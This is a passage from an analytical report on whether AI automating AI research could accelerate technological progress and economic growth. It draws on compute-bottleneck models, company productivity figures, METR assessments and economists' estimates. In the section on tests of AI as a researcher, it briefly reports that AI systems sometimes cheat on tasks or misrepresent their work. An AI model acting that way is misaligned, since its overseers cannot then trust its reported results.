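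If σ is exactly 1, a must still exceed b after a is reduced by compute's weight in research. With Chan and colleagues' values, the loop stalls if that weight is more than about 28 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is only a third of the cost of developing a model, so compute's weight may well be higher than that.

A value of σ below 1 still allows a large one-off jump. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that if σ is only slightly below 1, an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The maximum speed-up shrinks quickly as σ falls. The table assumes that labour and compute count equally today and that no effort is wasted.

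| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Greatest speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. As computing became far cheaper relative to staff, the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, which suggests that compute can do some of the work of employees. The first version of the model gives σ = 2.58, well above the threshold.

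The second version counts experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing got cheaper. The share of spending that went to wages fell, as happens when firms cannot replace the input that is getting more expensive. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without also adding large experiments.

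So the same ten years of data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. More efficient software alone wouldn't remove that requirement. It reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, but it also improves the largest training runs, and a test at full scale still uses as many chips as before.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For lack of data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, though the two estimates may separate research from training differently. An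 error in the ratio's level would not matter if the ratio never changed, but a constant ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed either, and that number is what Whitfill and Wu study in the second version. In the first version, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

Other evidence is equally mixed. Researchers already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and more capable researchers might get better at it. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the main training phase improve 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale, which suggests that small experiments miss much of what matters at large scale.

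Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. A trial could decide between their two versions by randomly assigning research teams different compute budgets and having them improve models of different sizes. Raw compute would be the right measure if a given budget produced as much progress on a large model as on a small one. If progress shrank as the model grew, the right measure would be the number of near-full-size experiments. The trial would also have to vary the number of researchers, human or automated, to find out whether adding more helps a team that is short of chips. Only the leading AI companies can easily run such a trial at the scale that matters.

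### Tasks that machines cannot do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work instantaneous. The remaining work still takes 10 days, so the project goes ten times faster, and no further improvement in AI at the automated part can speed it up more. Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. The table varies the first two, for work in which every task has to be done.

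| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times faster than people | AI 100 times faster | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 50-fold | 100-fold |
| 99.9% | 9.9-fold | 91-fold | 1,000-fold |

Once AI is fast, automating more of the tasks gains far more than making the AI faster still. The 90 per cent case in the table is an odd one to offer as reassurance, because a tenfold speed-up is what Ord warned about.

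Some readers of Harris's summary thought the bottleneck argument would rule out advances AI has already made. One wrote that bottlenecks had not stopped AI from becoming far better than people at chess and Go. This slightly misses Thorstad's point, since he says that bottlenecks slow growth, not that they prevent progress. Another reader made a stronger objection, that the inputs to AI progress can often substitute for one another. A company short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more.

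The most developed reply is that the unautomated share need not stay the same. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one raises productivity in others and a richer economy pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes super-exponential if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, and bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

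Suppose the tasks left to people limit the speed of research, no task can substitute for another, a is 1 and b is 0.5. Each time AI's efficiency doubles, ideas get harder to find, which cuts the percentage growth rate by 29 per cent. To keep growth steady, the share of work left to people has to shrink by 29 per cent with every doubling. If the share halves instead, the limit on the speed of research doubles, and growth ends up about 40 per cent faster. If it shrinks by only a tenth, the limit rises by 11 per cent, and growth ends up about 20 per cent slower.

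No one has measured how quickly it shrinks in practice. Chan and colleagues note that there is no empirical data on which research tasks will resist automation or how much they will hold back the rest. One task that may resist automation is judging which questions are worth pursuing, which researchers call taste. The six-year simulation also depends on feedback from other fields and the economy, so it doesn't show that software research could reach the same result alone.

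### Data and training time

Language models learned mostly from internet text, and according to Chan and colleagues, the supply is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have got around this by having a model make many attempts at a problem, using a computer to check which ones succeed, and training the model on the results. Much of AI research is similar, since an agent can change a training program and quickly find out whether it runs better.

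Biology is different because an experiment may take weeks and give a noisy answer. Tasks for which people disagree about what a good answer looks like are different too. A lack of data could therefore limit what the loop produces without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration like this, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, without matching gains in the broader abilities that most of the economy needs.

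If each generation requires a three-month training run, a company gets at most about four generations a year. Companies can go faster by continuing to improve a model after its main training. If training becomes ten times more efficient, they can also reach the same ability in nine days instead of 90, but they then give up the better model that a full 90 days would have produced. It is unknown how much either method can shorten the time between generations.

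### Which brakes could prevent it

Only some of these obstacles could keep the loop from accelerating at all: returns to research below 1, a share of human work that shrinks too slowly, and a need for experiments that grows along with the models. The last is the most serious, because the evidence for it is at least as good as the evidence against it and high returns to research would not overcome it. Obstacles that are each too weak to stop the loop could also stop it together. For example, progress can accelerate in Tadepalli's model even though people always keep some of the tasks, but the model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it doesn't rule out that the two obstacles together would prevent acceleration.

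Physical limits would cap an acceleration, and long training runs would delay it or spread it over years. A shortage of data would mostly determine which abilities improve fastest.

Most obstacles that rule out a self-sustaining acceleration still allow a single large jump in speed, unless labour is nearly useless without more chips. If experiments turn out to be the tightest limit, AI progress will depend on how fast companies can add computing power, which has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year across the industry.

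## How far AI has automated its own development

Leading AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own work AI does, and in autumn 2026 one of them let outside evaluators examine its private data. AI clearly does a large and fast-growing share of this work. How much this has sped up AI progress is less clear, because most of the figures measure activity rather than results.

### What the companies count

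Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. The figure covers only lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90 per cent or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

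The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. One reason may be that Claude's code has mostly added to what engineers wrote before, not replaced it. If output is eight times the old level and Claude writes 80 to 90 per cent of it, the remaining lines come to between 0.8 and 1.6 times the old total. Some of Claude's code is work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the time a person would have needed for it does not count as time saved. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

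Code is also only part of research. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from the eightfold figure how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. A reader discussing his model considered engineers who spend half their time on work other than coding. If each line of code still needs the same amount of other work, even instant coding can only double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI has sped up the other work too, or that less of it now goes into each line.

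A later Anthropic figure comes closer to measuring research itself. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, research and development would go at most 35 per cent faster. But AI also helps people with the other 74 per cent, so the real gain could be larger. The 26 per cent figure depends on how Anthropic divides research into tasks and what it counts as high-level supervision.

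OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much researchers use agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. These figures include agent work that fails as well as work that succeeds, so they don't show how much the agents achieved.

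OpenAI also published figures that come closer to measuring results. In August, its researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power. Agents succeeded more often than before, but people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI concluded that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of activity.

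### What researchers say about themselves

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Outside evaluators have been more sceptical of such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could have affected the answers. In a separate METR (2026) survey of technical workers, respondents reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed can increase more than value because people may spend some of the time they save on less important tasks. METR's own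 staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been.

In METR's well-known trial of AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had saved them time. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR (2026) thinks they probably save more time now, but it could not establish how much from its follow-up trial. Many programmers refused to join because they did not want to do any tasks without AI, so the trial would understate the benefit if those who would have gained most stayed away. METR also could not reliably measure the time spent on each task when someone had several agents working at once.

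Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would not show how much faster AI is progressing. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, which would mean roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough.

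Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes about ten times as much research labour. The estimate assumes that half of progress used to come from more training compute and half from better methods. If compute's contribution stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding those methods, and experiment compute stays fixed, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further.

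Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models, but such reports have been unreliable, so this is weak confirmation. The calculation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. If it were 0.5, no amount of extra labour could triple the pace of improvement in methods.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to estimate the loop's strength from such figures. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They ask how much each extra point must raise research productivity for the loop to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips.

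The calculation has three steps, with all percentages as logarithmic growth rates:

1. Doubling the compute used to train a model adds about 4.5 points, so one point takes about 15 per cent more compute. If better algorithms are as good as more chips, a 15 per cent gain in efficiency also adds one point.
2. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. That puts the returns to research at about 1, so a 15 per cent gain in efficiency takes about 15 per cent more research effort.
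3. For the loop to sustain itself, one more point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Otherwise, each gain produces a smaller one.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual rise by comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, it has risen by about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, each gain produces a further gain a little over half as large. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they take the result as a sign that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

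This comparison is very rough. The fourfold figure describes work with Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for a different model, Opus 4.8. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. Loop strength is the estimated rise divided by the required rise, and the loop sustains itself when this ratio is above 1.

| Assumption | Rise needed per point | Estimated rise per point | Loop strength |
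|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Labour is only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| Returns to research are 2.1, not 1 | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| AI makes staff 12 times as productive | 15% | 16% | 1.0 |

The value of 2.1 for the returns to research comes from the highest published estimate of algorithmic progress and would put the loop above the threshold even with the old productivity figure. The last row uses the 12-fold gain that staff now report informally. That row probably overstates the loop's strength, because the newer models behind the reported gain presumably score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

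An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points made staff only 10 per cent more productive in total, each of the last eight must have added about 16 per cent to reach fourfold. The loop would already have crossed the threshold, even though the average is still 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the rise per point is increasing. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But this growth could also raise the threshold. If OpenAI is putting much more effort into research but its algorithms are not improving correspondingly faster, the returns to research have fallen.

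### Tests of AI as a researcher

Controlled tests avoid some of the problems with surveys, and they show that AI is very good at improving something when people have defined success in advance. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating this as a 52-fold speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the original program was. A company's main training run may have much less room for improvement.

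AI has also done well on a more open problem. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find out whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. In 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000, the agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer well to full-size models.

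Judgement about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and showed Claude only the work up to that point. In 64 per cent of these cases, another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's. The best model in November 2025 scored 51 per cent. However, the researchers had chosen badly in all of these cases. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the copy acting as judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude may therefore be good at getting researchers out of dead ends but not yet better than they are at directing research.

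Chan and colleagues describe an early case in which an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which researchers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's.

AI is worse at finding out why something has gone wrong than at optimisation. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but solve few complex debugging problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

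Chan and colleagues note that AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people have to check even results that look successful. Another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite followed four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both judging what to pursue and carrying it out.

These findings tentatively suggest that AI is now better at reaching a defined goal than at choosing one or working out why a complex system fails, though the tests used different models and tasks. Anthropic argues that new ideas matter less than people think, because most AI progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could greatly speed up research before it has any original ideas. But if agents produce many results that only experts can recognise as wrong, checking them could take up much of the time they save. Anthropic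 has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

### Whether progress itself is faster

Measuring the pace of AI progress directly avoids having to infer it from productivity. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

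The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or it may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did.

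METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the 80 per cent estimate is right, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate. Outsiders cannot check this guess, because METR had to let Anthropic remove confidential material, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

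The loop could roughly double the pace of progress while companies keep adding people and chips, even if it is below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. With a loop strength of 0.56, an initial gain leads to a second gain 0.56 times as large, a third 0.32 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the initial gain.

The pace of AI progress also nearly doubled well before AI did much AI research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People can therefore cause an acceleration of this size by discovering a better way to train models. METR's comparison period starts at about the same time, so the acceleration it found would be in addition to this one.

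Both findings may also reflect progress in programming and mathematics more than in AI generally. In another analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, mostly in those two subjects, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training. It found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it may have missed a change.

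### What the figures can't settle about the next two years

Company statements may understate the acceleration as well as overstate it. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

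The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy also uses a doubling caused by AI as its warning threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That finding is informative about the near future, but a bottleneck may become visible only once everything around it has sped up. A doubling in the first year also wouldn't show whether AI was making each remaining improvement easier to find or using up the easy ones sooner.

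Progress over the next two years will depend heavily on whether each new model adds more to research than the last, and on whether that increase outpaces the growing difficulty of the work. A single estimate of today's speed cannot show this. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure how much productivity rises with more capable AI. A company could randomly assign researchers to older or newer models and repeat the trial with each release. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies for the missing spending figures, which would allow a proper estimate of the returns to research.

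## Whether faster AI would make the whole economy faster

AI could become much better at improving AI without making the economy grow much faster. The third claim in the case for concern could be wrong for several reasons. AI that is superb at tuning training programs may be mediocre at nursing or running a building site. Firms may leave capable AI unused for years because they have not reorganised their work around it. Even AI that everyone uses may mainly lower the price of things on which people already spend little.

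Faster AI would not necessarily make the whole economy faster, as the history of computing shows. The Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus calculated in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. Yet US productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and has been much slower since 1970. Production also needs labour, energy and materials, which did not improve nearly as fast.

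### When more people meant more ideas

The argument for a jump starts with very long-run history. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years, population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. Kremer explained this as a loop in which more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, and population rises to whatever level technology can feed, then

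people added per year = k × P × P

where P is the population and k is a constant. A population of 100 million that grows by 0.1 per cent a year will grow by 0.2 per cent a year once it reaches 200 million, and by 0.4 per cent at 400 million. The first doubling takes 500 years, the next 250 and the one after that 125, so the equation reaches infinity after 1,000 years.

The loop broke because people who became richer began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, since output can buy chips and chips can run more AI workers. Today, doubling the number of machines without adding people would raise output by only about a quarter, if machines earn a third of all income. But suppose machines do every job and each year produce output worth half their own value. If people spend a fifth of output on additional machines, beyond replacing those that wear out, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year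 without any extra people. If better technology then doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 20 per cent.

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with abrupt jumps between them. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years since industrialisation. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But there have been only two such jumps, which is very little to extrapolate from.

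Researchers also dispute the pre-industrial data. Hardly anyone counted populations before modern times, and the US Census Bureau lists estimates of world population in the year 1 that range from 170 million to 400 million. Estimates of early incomes are even less reliable. Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence in 2020 and argued that it is too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly for millennia or stayed slow until a single jump around the Industrial Revolution.

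Kremer had evidence independent of these long series. Rising seas cut off several regions from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This supports the idea that more people produce more ideas, though it is only a handful of cases. The case for an AI-driven jump therefore depends mainly on whether machines can replace workers, and much less on the shape of an ancient growth curve.

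### How slow the Industrial Revolution was

Industrialisation was the clearest rise in growth on record, but it was slow compared with today's forecasts. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker in Britain grew by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, or about 0.6 per cent a year. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam took decades to bring gains, which came only after 1830 because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy.

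People in the AI industry expect much faster growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several of their predictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30 per cent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, tells people to expect the economy to double in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100 per cent a year. Moll and Imas themselves consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. The table compares these rates with Britain's, which is for output per worker rather than total output.

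| Growth per year | Example | Time to grow by 46% | Size after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | Britain, 1780–1840 | 60 years | 1.1 times |
| 2% | US economy recently | 19 years | 1.3 times |
| 4.7% | Within Moll and Imas's baseline | 8 years | 2 times |
| 15% | Amodei's upper figure | 2.7 years | 8 times |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 1.4 years | 51 times |
| 100% | Douglas, as Moll and Imas read him | 7 months | 33,000 times |

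Even under the sceptics' baseline, the economy would grow as much in about eight years as Britain's did in 60. British wages barely rose during those 60 years, so many people could suffer from the change behind the growth even if the growth is not explosive.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. They use the Jones equation with estimates for the whole economy, in which research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year and total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that more labour and capital do not explain, grows by about 1.25 per cent.

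Because researchers duplicate one another's work, making progress ten times faster takes about 21.5 times the effort. The difficulty of finding new ideas also rises ten times as fast, so keeping up the pace requires effort to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 per cent. Over the decade, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would supply far more than that. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up improvements to its own software. Once AI research effort matches human effort, it still grows fivefold each year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress.

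Research also needs experiments and equipment, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. They expect AI to plan experiments far better, reuse old data, and replace some physical tests with simulations. But the result depends heavily on the equation, as one of their footnotes shows. If extra researchers run out of work they can do in parallel, so that progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, ten million times the effort makes productivity grow about 13 times as fast. That figure doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case is then no longer clear.

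They also point out that progress could average a century's worth even if medicine stood still, as long as fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough. Averaging makes their claim about technology more likely to be true, but it also makes the claim weaker evidence that the whole economy would speed up, since households spend most of their money on things like housing, food and care.

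For physical production, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on robots. Suppose automated factories can build more automated factories in two years and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so. The number of factories then grows by 32 per cent a year, doubling about every two and a half years. This growth would start gradually because people would have to build the first capable robots. Even 32 per cent is only slightly above the benchmark in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, which is 20 to 30 per cent annual growth in world output, or roughly ten times today's rate.

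### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus argued that whether faster AI would speed up the whole economy depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, the economy can shift towards whatever is improving fastest, and growth keeps rising. Otherwise, even enormous improvements in computing eventually stop mattering. He simulated an economy in which machines replace labour fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 1.25) and improve by 10 per cent a year. Growth took about 70 years to explode. Wages exploded too, although workers' share of income shrank almost to nothing.

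He then asked whether the US economy showed signs of heading that way, counting growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab now runs a revised version of his tests, and the table shows his results beside the lab's findings of 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace labour easily | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to measure |
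| Productivity growth rises | No | No break from recent levels |
| Owners of capital get a rising share of income | Yes, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped: could go either way |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, but over 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Statistics miss productivity gains | No | Dropped: no regular data |

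Nordhaus's dates are the weakest part of his case. He got them by extending past trends, but he was testing the hypothesis that those trends will steepen. In his own simulation, growth looks unremarkable for decades before it rises sharply. So his tests are better evidence that a singularity had not begun than that it was a century away.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* adds indicators such as interest rates and energy use, for a total of 12. It rates six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and finds nothing decisive overall. An indicator counts as at least mild evidence if it is in the top fifth of what the lab's model of past data would produce by chance, so two or three of the 12 should qualify even if nothing has changed. Six did, but many of the indicators move together, so they are not six independent pieces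 of evidence. The two strong results also continue trends that began well before modern AI. The lab compares recent values with 2010 levels, so the continuation of an existing trend counts as evidence.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel laureate, reached a much lower figure by adding up savings task by task. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the calculation. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20 per cent of the economy, automating 23 per cent of those would be profitable, and AI would cut the cost of the labour in them by 27 per cent. Labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the value of the work:

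0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Each input is a judgement, and multiplying the inputs magnifies small disagreements. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with 60 per cent of tasks exposed, half of those worth automating, savings of 40 per cent and a labour share of 57 per cent. They got 6.8 per cent, ten times Acemoglu's figure. In 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors used a similar model for the six years to 2030 and got 0.7, 3.1 or 13.4 per cent, depending on how far AI advances and spreads. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, put Acemoglu's estimate at about 0.55 per cent over the next decade, little changed from his earlier one.

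The assumption that AI can profitably do only a small share of tasks is harder to defend now that AI can do long pieces of work alone, although better AI does not by itself make firms reorganise. Whatever its inputs, the formula cannot produce accelerating growth, because it leaves out any feedback from AI to research or investment. Even if AI did every task at no cost, the formula would give only a one-off gain equal to labour's share of income, a little over half. Acemoglu's number is a reasonable estimate of what cheaper office work is worth, but it is not a test of whether an explosion is possible.

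### Why diffusion could take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They separate inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They argue that a breakthrough speeds up the first stage, but the other two still depend on how quickly people, firms and laws change.

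Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electricity. Productivity statistics showed little benefit for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be especially cautious about adopting AI where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. They also warn against judging how far AI has spread by the number of users. In 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

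Some of this may not carry over to AI. Firms can use AI through computers and networks they already own, and Kishtainy notes that information technology raised productivity much faster than steam did. An AI system that could do a whole job might also require less reorganisation than a motor, since firms already know how to hire workers. New firms built around AI could displace old ones that never adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if a single country waived its permit rules and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry.

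Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, and that standard growth theory allows economic growth to explode too. They still think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely within 15 years. It would require fast automation across the whole economy and buyers for all the extra output, with no cyber incidents destroying much of the gain. AI would also have to make technology advance explosively, and people would have to keep spending on the goods that machines make. Agriculture shows why that last condition is hard to meet. It became vastly more productive but shrank to less than 1 per cent of the US economy. Explosive technological progress may not be necessary, since the machine economy described earlier grew by 10 per cent a year through reinvestment alone, though only because machines did every job. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and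 Future AI*, also stress that weak links restrain growth.

Slow diffusion would not stop AI companies from using AI in their own research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI company can turn better models into revenue or investment and buy more chips, even if the rest of the economy hardly changes. Slow diffusion is therefore a much stronger argument against a sudden economic transformation than against an intelligence explosion.

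### What the productivity figures show

Some economists already see AI's effects in US data. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the ten-year average. He thinks firms are starting to profit after years of reorganising around AI. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted by Fortune (2026), noted that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* had found no trace of AI in the national figures, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision.

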